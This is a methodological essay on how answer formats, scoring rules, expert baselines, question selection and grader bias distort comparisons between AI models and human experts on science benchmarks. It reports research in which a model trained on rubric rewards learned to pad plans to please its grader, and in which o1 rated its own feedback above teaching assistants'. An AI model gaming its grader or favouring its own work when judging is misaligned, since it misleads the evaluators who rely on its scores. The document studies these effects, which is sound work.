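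HealthBench Professional also deducts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so an answer of 4,000 characters loses about six points. This reduces the benefit of padding, but a short answer still loses points for whatever it leaves out.

The Chinese benchmark *MedRealMM* (2026) uses conversations from JD Health, an online clinic that strictly limits the length of each reply a doctor sends. The researchers therefore included a length limit in the rubric for each case, which holds models to a restriction the doctors had worked under. This is fair only if the models know the limit before they answer, as the doctors did.

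## Differences in answer format, scoring rules and question sets

Two test-takers who know the same amount can get very different scores if they answer in different formats. Suppose someone fully knows the answers to 40% of a test's questions, partly knows another 30%, and has no idea about the rest. On a partly known question, this person can rule out two of four options, correctly judge four of six true-or-false statements, or earn half the points on a rubric, depending on the format. They guess whenever the format allows it.

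| Format and scoring rule | Fully known (40%) | Partly known (30%) | Unknown (30%) | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice, four options | 100% | 50% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Rubric, average share of points | 100% | 50% | 0% | 55% |
| Select all that apply, six statements, no partial credit | 100% | 25% | 1.6% | 48% |
| Rubric, pass mark at 70% of points | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Short answer, right or wrong | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

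If humans took the single-choice version and the model took the short-answer version, the humans would score 22.5 points higher than an equally knowledgeable model.

Single-choice questions also narrow real differences in scores, because the arm that knows less gains more from guessing. An arm that knows 20% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest scores 40% on average, while an arm that knows 60% scores 70%, so a 40-point gap in knowledge becomes a 30-point gap in scores.

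### Select-all questions and partial credit

Questions that require every correct statement and no incorrect one have the opposite effect. If a test-taker judges each statement correctly with probability p, and the n statements are independent, then

chance of full credit = pⁿ

With six statements, 85% accuracy per statement gives a score of about 38% and 90% accuracy gives about 53%, so a 5-point difference in accuracy becomes a difference of about 15 points in the score.

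| Statements per question | Score at 85% per statement | Score at 90% per statement | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52% | 66% | 13 points | 1.3 |
| 6 | 38% | 53% | 15 points | 1.4 |
| 10 | 20% | 35% | 15 points | 1.8 |

The strict rule is defensible because one false belief about a procedure can ruin an experiment, and it's fair if it applies to both arms. But a score 1.8 times as high doesn't mean 1.8 times as much knowledge.

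Giving partial credit to only one arm distorts the comparison. Two arms that both judge 85% of statements correctly would score 85% with partial credit and 38% without, a 47-point gap due entirely to the scoring rule. The rule can also reverse a ranking. If only the weaker arm gets partial credit, it scores 85% while the stronger arm scores 53%.

Converting the share of statements judged correctly into the share of questions earning full credit requires the answers to individual statements. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not. For example, a specialist might get every statement right on 70% of the questions and guess at random on each statement in the rest. This person also judges 85% of statements correctly, but earns full credit on about 70% of questions instead of the 38% the formula gives.

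Rubric scores also depend on the scoring rule. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) scored the same answers to 750 life-science tasks by the average share of rubric points earned and by the share of tasks that reached a 70% pass mark. GPT-Rosalind, a specialised OpenAI model, earned 57.6% of the points and passed 36.1% of tasks, while GPT-5.5 earned 51.9% and passed 25.7%. GPT-Rosalind therefore led by about 6 percentage points under the first rule and 10 under the second. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points but passed less than a fifth of the time.

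Liu and colleagues report no human score. If scientists had averaged 45% on some version of the test, a careless reader could put GPT-Rosalind 13 points ahead of the scientists or 9 points behind, depending on which of the model's two scores the reader used.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) is one of the most widely used comparisons between models and scientists. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory problems in virology, and some include images. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the flagship model it released in September, each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects exactly the right set. The 36 virologists in the human baseline averaged 22.1%, while Astra scored 55.8%.

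Zhang and colleagues report that the experts had not seen the questions before and answered in the same select-all format as the models, so the human and model scores are comparable in format and scoring rule. Astra's score was two and a half times the experts'. If every question had six independent statements, these scores would correspond to 91% accuracy per statement for Astra and 78% for the experts, a difference of 13 percentage points.

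OpenAI previously asked virology questions as single choice. Its *Deep research system card*, published in 2025 for a model that browses the web and writes reports, gives results for an earlier set of 350 such questions. The released model scored 55%, almost the same as Astra's score a year and a half later on a much stricter version of the test. Because the formats differ, the similar scores don't show that OpenAI's models made no progress in virology.

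Comparing the experts' 22.1% with the 2025 result would be just as misleading, since random guessing among four options scores 25%. OpenAI stated that all its models scored above the average human baseline on that test. That comparison is informative only if the people in the baseline also answered single-choice questions.

### Experts who answer only part of the test

Human experts and models did not answer the same set of questions in the virology test. Models answer every question, whereas Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons*, quote the test's developers as saying that experts averaged 22.1% on questions specifically in their own sub-areas.

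The 22.1% baseline comes from specialists who each answered questions on the subject they know best, so it is harder to beat than one from virologists answering questions drawn at random from across the field. Probably no single virologist could reach that score on the whole test. The baseline is the right comparison for a claim that a model does as well as the specialist one would ask, but it understates the model's lead over a typical virologist facing a broad range of problems.

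The questions in one sub-area can also be easier than those in another. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and a model scores 60% on the easy questions and 20% on the hard ones, for 40% overall. An expert who answers only the questions in their own field, all of them easy, scores 50%. The expert's score is 10 points above the model's overall score, even though the model scored 10 points higher on the questions they both answered.

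Select-all questions make scores harder still to compare, because the number of statements varies. Someone who judges 85% of statements correctly scores 52% on four-statement questions and 20% on ten-statement ones. An expert's score could therefore depend heavily on how many statements the question writers in that field tended to include.

Small subsets also let luck widen the spread of expert scores, which matters when evaluators set a threshold at a percentile of those scores. If all the experts were equally good, with a 22% chance of answering each question correctly, and each answered only ten questions, the 80th-percentile expert would score 30%. With 100 questions each, that expert would score about 25%. On the real test, OpenAI estimates 80th-percentile performance at 31%, based on a 78th-percentile score of 30.8%. Some of the gap between that and the 22.1% average may be luck, in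 which case the threshold is too high and models pass it later than they should. Astra's score is so far above the threshold that this hardly matters now.

SecureBio still often gives experts only some of the questions, as it notes in its assessment of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, tested in April 2026. The assessment reports the model's average score over at least ten runs and the percentage of experts the model outperformed. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the virology test and outperformed every expert who took it.

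The model also outperformed every expert but one on World Class Biology, a set of 96 open-ended questions on rare specialist knowledge. The exception had answered only two questions. It's reasonable to set this person aside, because someone with a 40% chance of answering each question correctly gets both right 16% of the time and then outscores any model without a perfect score. But an expert with the same ability gets both wrong 36% of the time and then counts as one more expert whom the model has beaten.

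Averaging ten runs makes the model's score very stable (SecureBio gives a margin of 0.3 points on the virology test), while each expert attempts a handful of questions once. That margin covers only variation between runs, not the much larger uncertainties from the choice of questions and from the experts' scores.

The percentile is easiest to interpret if evaluators recalculate the model's score on each expert's own questions. SecureBio does not specify whether it did this. The choice is unlikely to change the conclusion on the virology test for a model as far ahead of the experts as GPT-5.5, but it could easily change the conclusion for a model near the expert average.

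Models, too, are scored on only some of the questions when SecureBio excludes refusals. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, yet its score on the questions it answered was higher than GPT-5.5's score. SecureBio marks such scores with a warning.

### ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to written answers

ProtocolQA shows how evaluators can change a test's format while keeping the comparison fair. It began as a multiple-choice part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests from the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question presents a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added, describes the disappointing result, and asks how to fix the procedure. LAB-Bench's human experts reportedly scored 79%, and OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview scored 81%.

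OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions so that test-takers had to write a short answer instead of choosing one. It then collected a new human baseline from 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%. The deep research model scored 27% to 28%, depending on whether it could browse the web.

If OpenAI had kept the old baseline, the model would have appeared to trail the experts by about 51 points. Against the new baseline, it trails the median by about 14 points. More than two thirds of the apparent gap would have come from comparing a written test with a multiple-choice one.

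The loss of guessing can't fully explain the drop from 79% to 42%. With four options, experts who knew 72% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 79%, so removing guessing would lower their score only to about 72%. People also find it easier to recognise a sensible fix in a list than to think of it themselves, and a list rules out every other possible cause of the problem. But the two groups were made up of different experts, and OpenAI used only some of the questions, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of format alone.

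By September 2026, Astra had reached 41.4% on the same 108 questions, about the same as the median expert. However, the questions test the ability to find planted errors. Ho and Berg point out that a person in a real laboratory could look up the correct published protocol, and they doubt that good scores on multiple-choice or similar tests show that a model would give people much uplift.

### BioLP-bench and the meaning of "expert"

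BioLP-bench, created by Igor Ivanov in 2024, also tests whether a model can find mistakes in biological protocols. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the task as finding the mistake that would make an experiment fail while ignoring harmless changes. Test-takers write their answers, and a model grades them.

The human baseline is 38.4%, and OpenAI reported in its deep research card that o3-mini and all its later models beat it. In the same card, every model scored below the experts on the written version of ProtocolQA. Both tests cover protocol troubleshooting, so it's odd that the same models did better than experts on one and worse on the other.

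Differences between the experts may explain this. Ivanov has warned that he could afford only graduate students for the BioLP-bench "expert baseline", whereas LAB-Bench used PhD-level scientists, and that he doubts the two groups are comparable. OpenAI's baseline for the written ProtocolQA also came from people with PhDs. In LabOPBench, PhD participants outscored undergraduates by about 15 points, so participants' level of training can change a baseline considerably.

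The difference in populations also affects results that look consistent. On multiple-choice ProtocolQA, o1-preview scored 81% and people scored 79%. On BioLP-bench, it scored 36% and people scored 38%. It seems to match human experts on both tests, but if the human groups differed as Ivanov describes, it matched PhD-level scientists on one and only graduate students on the other.

Ivanov was also puzzled that models with similar ProtocolQA scores could score very differently on his test, BioLP-bench. GPT-4o scored 53% on ProtocolQA and 17% on BioLP-bench, while an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% and 7.1%. Guessing accounts for part of this. If two models know 17% and 7.1% of the answers and guess among four options on the rest, they score about 38% and 30%, so the ratio between their scores falls from 2.4 to about 1.25. Guessing doesn't explain why both models scored well above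 those levels on ProtocolQA, where the questions also describe what went wrong.

BioLP-bench's 800 questions come from only 11 protocols. A graduate student who has used one of these protocols has an advantage on about 70 questions. The human baseline therefore depends on who took part much more than one would expect with 800 questions.

### Mean, median, consensus and best attempt

Evaluators have to reduce experts' scores to a single number, even when they use one group of experts and one set of questions. OpenAI has published three such numbers for its multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. The 80th-percentile expert scored 63%, and the expert consensus scored 80%. For its earlier model o1, OpenAI gave a median expert score of 57% on what appears to be the same test.

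Astra scored 63.3%. That is 6 points above the median expert, level with the 80th percentile, and 17 points below the consensus. All three statements are correct, and a headline could use any of them. (If refusals count as correct answers, which OpenAI does to get an upper bound, Astra's score rises to 90%.)

A consensus score is based on the answer that most experts gave to each question. It is usually higher than the typical individual's score because the majority outvotes scattered mistakes. If nine people each have an independent 60% chance of answering a two-option question correctly, the majority is right 73% of the time. The closest equivalent for a model is the answer it gives most often over several runs. Comparing an expert consensus with a single model run usually favors the experts, because only their answers are pooled.

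OpenAI's labels for these baselines have changed. It called the 54% on written ProtocolQA the consensus score in 2025 and again in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), but called it the 80th-percentile score in the Astra card. The virologists' 22.1% is labeled the median in the GPT-5.4 card and the mean in the Astra card. The consensus and 80th-percentile scores could coincide, but they were 17 points apart on the tacit-knowledge test. Astra scores below 54% under either label, but the interpretation of that result depends on whether 54% represents a group's consensus or one high-scoring scientist.

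High percentiles are also sensitive to individual scores in small groups. For TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about unpublished protocols, OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of 12 experts, which is 36.4%. That figure depends mostly on the third-best score. Replacing one strong participant could move the threshold by several points, though Astra's score of 48.4% is 12 points above it.

For models, the corresponding choice is between the average attempt and the best of several. OpenAI's deep research card gives both, though for cybersecurity rather than science. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the model with web access succeeded on 29.6% of single attempts and solved 70% of the puzzles at least once in 12 attempts. If every puzzle were equally hard, one would expect the second figure to be nearly 99%. It was lower because the model failed some puzzles every time, so the average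 alone can't show how much repeated attempts add.

Combining tests adds another choice. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, compared 27 models with published expert baselines on eight tests, using the scale

normalised score = (model − expert) ÷ (1 − expert)

On the normalised scale, zero means the model equals the experts and one means a perfect score. Suppose a model scores 44% on one test, where experts score 22%, and 85% on another, where experts score 79%. Its normalised scores are about 0.28 and 0.29, although it leads the experts by 22 percentage points on the first test and 6 on the second. If less experienced people had taken the second test and scored 69%, the model's normalised score would be about 0.52. A common scale makes results easier to plot, but each normalised score still depends on who the experts were and how they answered.

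### Questions chosen because people got them right

Evaluators often discard questions that experts get wrong, since a wrong answer from an expert may mean that the question is ambiguous or the answer key is mistaken. This improves the test but makes those experts' scores unsuitable as a baseline. GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, is commonly described as containing questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. If so, the checkers score 100% on it because of how the questions were selected.

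New experts would not. Suppose experts have a 90% chance on half the questions in a pool and a 50% chance on the other half, so that they average 70%. Two experts both succeed on 81% of the easier questions and 25% of the harder ones. Keeping only those questions leaves a set in which about 76% are easier ones, and new experts would average about 81% on it. The same level of expertise now has three scores:

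| Who answers | Which questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Any experts | Full pool | 70% |
| New experts | Selected questions | 81% |
| The two experts whose answers decided the selection | Selected questions | 100% |

A model exactly as good as these experts would score 81% on the selected questions. It would look 19 points worse than people when compared with the selecting experts' 100%, and 11 points better when compared with the 70% from the full pool, so only the new experts provide a fair comparison.

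Selecting questions that non-experts failed makes the non-expert baseline too low. If novices have a 30% chance of answering each question correctly and evaluators keep only the questions that one novice got wrong, that novice scores zero on the final set, while a new novice would still average 30%. Using the zero as the control arm's score would overstate AI uplift by 30 percentage points. Removing questions that current models can answer likewise makes those models' scores too low.

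Liu and colleagues used a milder form of selection, accepting a task only if its answer was verifiable or at least 90% of domain experts agreed on it. This helps keep the answer key accurate but removes the questions on which specialists disagree, so a human baseline collected on the remaining tasks would measure experts where they are most reliable.

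## Differences in who grades and how graders treat human and model writing

Even if two arms answer the same questions in the same format, and one grader marks every answer with one rubric, the arms can still get unequal treatment. Graders make mistakes, and they can make more of them on one kind of writing than on another. Two rates describe a grader's reliability. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that the grader fails. Together with the true rate, the share of answers that really are correct, they determine the pass rate that evaluators see:

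observed pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose half the answers in each arm are correct. If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 on model text, the observed pass rate is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5, or 52.5%. If it has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 on human text, the observed pass rate is 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 45%. The model appears to lead by 7.5 points only because the grader's error rates differ between arms, which is called differential grading error.

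These rates are invented, but ordinary writing habits could produce them. Models tend to spell out every point in full sentences, so a grader can easily recognise a correct answer but may also accept a wrong one that reads well. A scientist may answer in half a line and skip a step that seems obvious. A grader who needs to see that step will fail some correct answers, but will rarely pass a short wrong one.

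The same four rates have different effects on easy and hard tests:

| True rate in both arms | Observed, model text | Observed, human text | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 13.0% | 5.5 points | 1.42 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 45.0% | 7.5 points | 1.17 |
| 90% | 86.5% | 77.0% | 9.5 points | 1.12 |

On very hard tests, mistaken passes can outnumber correct ones. If only 5% of answers are correct and the grader's specificity is 0.90, it wrongly passes 9.5% of all answers and correctly passes fewer than 5%. With 5% of answers correct, a difference of 0.05 in specificity changes the measured pass rate by almost 5 points, while a difference of 0.10 in sensitivity changes it by only half a point.

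A grader's overall accuracy can hide differences in how it treats human and model text. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity 0.85 on model text, while on human text they are 0.85 and 0.95. If half the answers in each group are correct, the grader is right 90% of the time on both, yet it passes 55% of model answers and 45% of human answers.

Results are also distorted when a grader has the same error rates for both arms, though less dangerously, because equal error rates shrink real differences. If the human-text rates above hold for both arms and the true rates are 10% and 30%, the observed rates are 13% and 29%, and the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.2.

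### A model that graded its own feedback and other people's

The most direct evidence comes from teaching. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) collected written feedback on 90 student answers from an introductory programming course. Nine teaching assistants wrote 30 messages each, and OpenAI's o1 wrote one message for every answer. The rubric gave up to two points for each of five criteria, such as identifying a flaw and not giving away the solution. Three of the researchers marked all 360 messages without being told who had written them, and took the median mark on each criterion. Then o1 marked the same messages with the same rubric.

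Human raters gave o1's feedback an average of 8.50 out of 10 and the assistants' feedback 7.91. When o1 graded, it scored the assistants' feedback lower than the human raters had and its own higher. Both differences were statistically significant, although Chen and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. Relying on o1's scores alone would have led to the correct conclusion that o1 beat the average assistant, but would have overstated its lead.

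The human raters and o1 also ranked the assistants differently, so self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, can't be the whole explanation. The human raters gave one assistant an average of 9.63 and another 7.03, while o1 rated them about equally. The human raters had also gone through three rounds of practice marking and discussion, whereas o1 received only the finished rubric. Two human raters gave the same mark on a criterion about 79% of the time, compared with about 69% for a human rater and o1. Some of that difference may come from conventions that the raters settled in discussion. Missing those conventions doesn't obviously explain why o1 was stricter with the assistants and more generous to itself.

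There is no answer key for good feedback, so the human marks serve as the reference. If the human raters favored the way assistants write, o1 would look biased even if it were not. The study shows that o1 and the human raters differed in how they treated human and model writing, but concluding that o1 was biased requires trusting the human raters. In science, evaluators can sometimes determine which grader is right by checking whether an answer is true.

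Using another model as the grader may not solve the problem. Wataoka and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that language models give higher marks to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A model's writing tends to be predictable to other models with similar training, so a grader from another company might still favour model text.

Chen and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Scarlatos and colleagues in which GPT-4 graded feedback written by GPT-4 and by maths teachers. GPT-4's feedback earned nearly perfect marks, but Scarlatos and colleagues suspected that using GPT-4 as the grader had inflated them. GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators 76% of the time, which still leaves plenty of room for errors that favour either the model or the teachers.

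### Length, tone and training for the grader

Preference for one's own writing is hard to separate from preference for long answers. In the feedback study, o1's messages averaged 61 words and the assistants' messages averaged 35. Across the ten authors, human raters tended to give longer messages higher marks, but the correlation (about 0.5) was not statistically significant. The assistant who wrote the most, at 83 words a message, scored slightly below the assistants' average.

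Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, isolated such features by changing the surface of an answer while keeping its content. They took model-written answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and had seven models grade them with and without the changes. Some changes added a few explanatory phrases, scholarly terms or an academic-style citation. Others only put a label such as "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of the answer. Human evaluators confirmed that the rewrites of length and tone had not changed the quality of the answers.

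Many of these changes did not move the score. Among those that did, unfavourable cues brought large penalties, while favourable ones shifted scores over a narrower range. Some of these cues, such as labelling an answer "GPT-2", matter little for comparisons with people because they would not appear in a scientific evaluation. Length, citations and formal vocabulary matter more, because models supply them routinely and a busy scientist may not. The experiment can't show how many points a real scientist loses this way, since models wrote all the original answers.

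Models can also learn to write for a grader. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. They rewarded it for the rubric items that an autograder, a copy of the untrained model, marked as satisfied. In early experiments the plans grew much longer, so the researchers capped them at 750 words. A longer plan has more chances to cover a rubric item, and the researchers cite evidence that model graders also favour length itself.

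Even with the cap, the model learned to write what its grader scored highly. The grader's scores kept rising during training, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger grader not used in training. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect inflated the weaker grader's scores.

In the formula, this kind of training can lower a grader's specificity on the trained model's text without changing it on human text, because people in a human baseline have had no such training. The risk is greatest when the developer trained the model with a grader similar to the one used in the evaluation.

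### Leniency that varies with the grader

Goel and colleagues found that models small enough to run on their own machines were often too lenient as graders. They made the training grader stricter, and brought its grading closer to that of stronger models, by telling it to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it. They also had three leading models compare plans from before and after training. The table shows how often each preferred the trained model's plan.

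| Source of the research goals | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning papers | 62.2% | 51.8% | 80.0% |
| Preprints in eight subjects | 55.9% | 29.3% | 64.8% |
| Medical papers | 60.7% | 28.5% | 69.1% |

On medical goals, GPT-5 and Gemini judged the plans better after training, while Claude judged them worse. Human experts judged only plans for machine-learning goals and preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. Models wrote every plan, so the table doesn't directly show how graders treat human writing. But if graders disagree this much about two versions of one model, the choice of grader could easily determine whether a model or a scientist scores higher when the two are close.

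Model graders do not always go easy on model text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared model graders with human raters on nine sets of texts, seven of which used graded scales. On six of those seven, all three language models in the main comparison (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) gave lower average marks than the human raters. These sets included replies written by AI assistants.

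The model graders were strictest on essays by people learning English. Human raters put 36.3% of their marks in the top two levels, while none of the three models put more than 4.2% there. This is only weak evidence that model graders undervalue human writing, because the essays differ from the other texts in task and scale as well as authorship. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. They also cite research in which model graders penalised minor errors that human graders discounted. Human answers probably contain more typing and grammar mistakes than model answers, so penalising such errors could reduce a grader's sensitivity on human text.

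Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns probabilities instead of written verdicts, was the one exception to this pattern. In its better configuration, it matched the human mark on 51.0% of the essay criteria, compared with between 14% and 30% for the three language models. Human raters matched one another's average 51.4% of the time. Models therefore don't always mark human essays harshly, although Rao and Callison-Burch have no explanation for the Decider's success.

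The two sets with yes-or-no criteria show no clear disadvantage for human writers. The three language models agreed with human graders on 76% to 79% of criteria for students' chemistry answers and on 70% to 80% for chatbots' medical replies. But these figures measure overall accuracy on two different tasks, and as the earlier example showed, pass rates can differ by 10 points even when accuracy is equal.

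### Why blinding is incomplete

Evaluators often blind graders by withholding the name of the study arm that produced an answer. This prevents graders from marking an answer down because it is labeled as a model's, but its length and format can still hint at its source. In Zhang and colleagues' novice study, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer than those written without it and were more often formatted as lists. In the feedback study, seven of the nine assistants averaged between 17 and 38 words a message, while o1 averaged 61, so raters could often have guessed the author from length alone.

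A correct guess about the author does no harm if the grader ignores it, but style can influence graders even if they never guess. A grader who finds lists easier to check against a rubric may miss fewer correct points in them, which raises sensitivity for the arm that writes more lists, even when the author's name is withheld.

The problem also affects comparisons between two human arms, because assisted novices often hand in prose that a model partly wrote. Suppose a grader treats assisted answers like the model text in the first example and unassisted answers like the human text. If the true rate were 50% in both arms, the study would report 7.5 points of uplift when the true uplift was zero.

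A preference for AI-assisted prose can't affect scores on Zhang and colleagues' select-all tests, which depend only on which statements a person selects. It could affect scores on their Long-Form Virology exercise, but the control arm scored higher there. Such a preference can't have produced that result, though it could have made the AI-assisted arm's deficit look smaller than it was.

### Whose answers an autograder was checked on

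Before relying on an autograder, evaluators usually compare its marks with those of experts on a sample of answers. If the sample contains only model answers, the comparison measures the autograder's sensitivity and specificity on model answers but not on human ones.

On the laboratory benchmark LabOPBench, PhD participants beat the best model by 2.2 points. Li and colleagues checked the benchmark's two model judges against human experts on one model's answers, but report no such check on answers written by people. If the judges favoured human answers by even a tenth of a mark per question, that bias would more than account for the lead.

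Using two judges helps less than one might expect, because model graders often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident errors of Jev, another model that returns probabilities, and found that the three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time. If the errors were independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Two judges can therefore both wrongly mark a scientist's terse answer as incorrect.

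*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), has a similar limit. It compares five ways of setting up an autograder on four sets of texts that experts had marked. The simplest, which puts the whole rubric into one prompt, generally worked best. On 48 open-ended biology answers, GPT-4.1 with this method differed from the experts' marks by an average of 12% of the scale, compared with 18.7% for three people without advanced biology training. GPT-4.1's advantage was not statistically significant in the most cautious analysis.

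This is useful evidence for anyone who wants to grade models cheaply. It doesn't show that the autograder would grade scientists' answers fairly, because the model Mistral-7B wrote all 48 answers. AI agents produced the material in the other biology set, and models wrote the responses in a safety test. The only human writing was argumentative essays by school students. Today's leading models probably make fewer and subtler mistakes than Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, so the grader's specificity could be lower on their answers.

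The RAND report's main measure is average absolute error, which, like mean squared error, doesn't distinguish consistent errors from errors that cancel out. A grader with an average error of 12% of the scale on both human and model answers would create a gap of 24 percentage points if it always marked models too high and people too low. Dev and colleagues also chart the direction of the errors on each set of texts, but no set contains both human and model answers, so a difference between sets could come from the task instead of the author. They advise benchmark developers to check autograders against experts in the relevant field before using them. For a comparison with people, that check has to include people's answers.

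When evaluators test a grader on a mix of human and model answers, a combined result can hide whether it is grading the answers or recognising who wrote them. One of the sets that Rao and Callison-Burch used contains answers from ChatGPT and from Reddit users. A rule that considers only which of the two wrote an answer matches the human marks 68.1% of the time, while the three language-model graders matched them 65% to 72% of the time. ChatGPT and Reddit answers may differ in quality, but a grader that had learned only to recognise ChatGPT's style would look about as reliable as one that read every answer. Separate figures for each author type would expose such a grader.

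The sample also has to be large. Suppose a grader's sensitivity is 0.95 on model text and 0.85 on human text, and evaluators check it on 24 correct answers from each arm. The 95% margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 17 points, so the check would probably miss the difference. With 200 correct answers from each arm, the margin falls to about 6 points.

### Different graders for different arms

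If different people or models grade each arm, their standards can differ even when neither favours a particular kind of writing. The scores for the research plans give an idea of how large this effect can be. Human experts judged that the trained model's plans satisfied 79.8% of rubric items on machine-learning goals, while the three leading models gave the same trained model 35.7% on computer-science goals.

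The goals were different, but much of the gap probably comes from the marking rules. Goel and colleagues told the model graders to reject an item if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, such as giving specific detail and avoiding needless cost. The human experts generally accepted an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. If experts had marked plans written by scientists while the models marked plans written by AI, the choice of graders could have raised the scientists' scores by tens of points relative to the AI's.

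Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported the same score for their models on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but used different graders. Google DeepMind had the Olympiad's official coordinators mark its model's proofs by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's proofs independently and then agree on each score. Both models solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points out of 42, the lowest score that won a gold medal.

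Losing one more point would have reduced either result to a silver-medal score. Google DeepMind's result is easier to compare with the students' scores because the coordinators marked both. The medallists who graded OpenAI's proofs may have been just as strict, or stricter, and the company published the proofs so that others could check them. But finding a proof valid doesn't show whether a coordinator would have deducted a point for an omitted step. Settling that would require coordinators to mark OpenAI's proofs, or the medallists to mark a sample of students' work.

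Students also have team leaders who discuss each script with the coordinators and can point out where a messy proof earns marks. Scientists who take part in a benchmark study usually get no chance to explain a terse answer.

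## Re-grading one arm and not the other

Evaluators often re-grade answers because someone finds a mistake in the answer key, graders discover that they have read a criterion differently, or a better autograder comes out. They may also re-grade when a participant or developer disputes a result, as team leaders do at the Mathematical Olympiad. These are all good reasons, and the new marks are usually more accurate.

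A model's answers are easy to re-grade or replace with a fresh run, but the people who took the test are no longer available, and their answers may not have been kept. A correction applied to only one arm creates a new mismatch, even if every change is right.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on 10 of them. Under the old key, people score 60 and the model scores 58. On the 10 faulty questions, people give 6 correct answers and the model gives 8, but none of these answers earn marks.

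| Answers re-graded | People | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither arm | 60 | 58 | People lead by 2 |
| Both arms | 66 | 66 | Tie |
| Model only | 60 | 66 | Model leads by 6 |
| People only | 66 | 58 | People lead by 8 |

The comparison is off by 2 points with the faulty key, and by 6 if the key is corrected for the model alone. In general, if the correction changes the human score by h points and the model score by m points, the original comparison is off by the difference between h and m, and the half-corrected one is off by h. When both scores rise, re-grading only the model therefore makes the comparison worse unless the model gains more than twice as much as people do.

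Correcting an answer key usually raises scores, because the old key marked right answers wrong and few people are likely to have given the same wrong answer as the key. A human score still based on the old key is therefore probably too low. But if the key's error is a common mistake, correcting it can lower scores, because everyone who made that mistake loses marks.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The selection process for the 2,500 questions of *Humanity's Last Exam* tends to favour questions with wrong answer keys. The organisers forwarded a question to expert reviewers only if several leading models had failed it (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), and a model that answers correctly counts as failing if the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have wrong keys and models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter then removes four fifths of the sound questions and almost none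 of the faulty ones, which raises the faulty share from 5% to about 21%.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an analysis by FutureHouse, the organisation behind LAB-Bench. FutureHouse judged about 29% of the exam's biology and chemistry answers incorrect or misleading based on the published literature. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

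Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Their experts confirmed 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Among the biology and medicine questions they did not confirm outright, 38% of the answers were wrong. They then ran current models on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions.

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Gain |
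|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 7.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 8.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 10.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 11.5 points |

Models gained between 30 and 40 points on the questions whose text or answer had changed. Gains on the whole exam varied too much between models for anyone to correct a human score by adding a standard amount.

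Zhai and colleagues had to rerun the models instead of re-marking their old answers, because some corrections changed the questions. People who answered a garbled question have not answered the corrected one either, so fully correcting a human baseline may require new testing as well as new marking.

Models proposed some of the corrections and attempted each question eight times to help reviewers spot suspicious questions, but human experts made the final decisions. If a model's proposal sometimes swayed an unsure expert, the new answer key may be slightly biased towards answers that models tend to give.

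Phan and colleagues write of a gap between models and "the expert human frontier", but their main results list only models. The humans in that comparison are, in effect, the question writers, who score 100% because their own answers are the key. Wherever Zhai and colleagues replaced a wrong answer, the question's writer had been wrong. Re-grading would therefore lower this implied human score while raising the models' scores.

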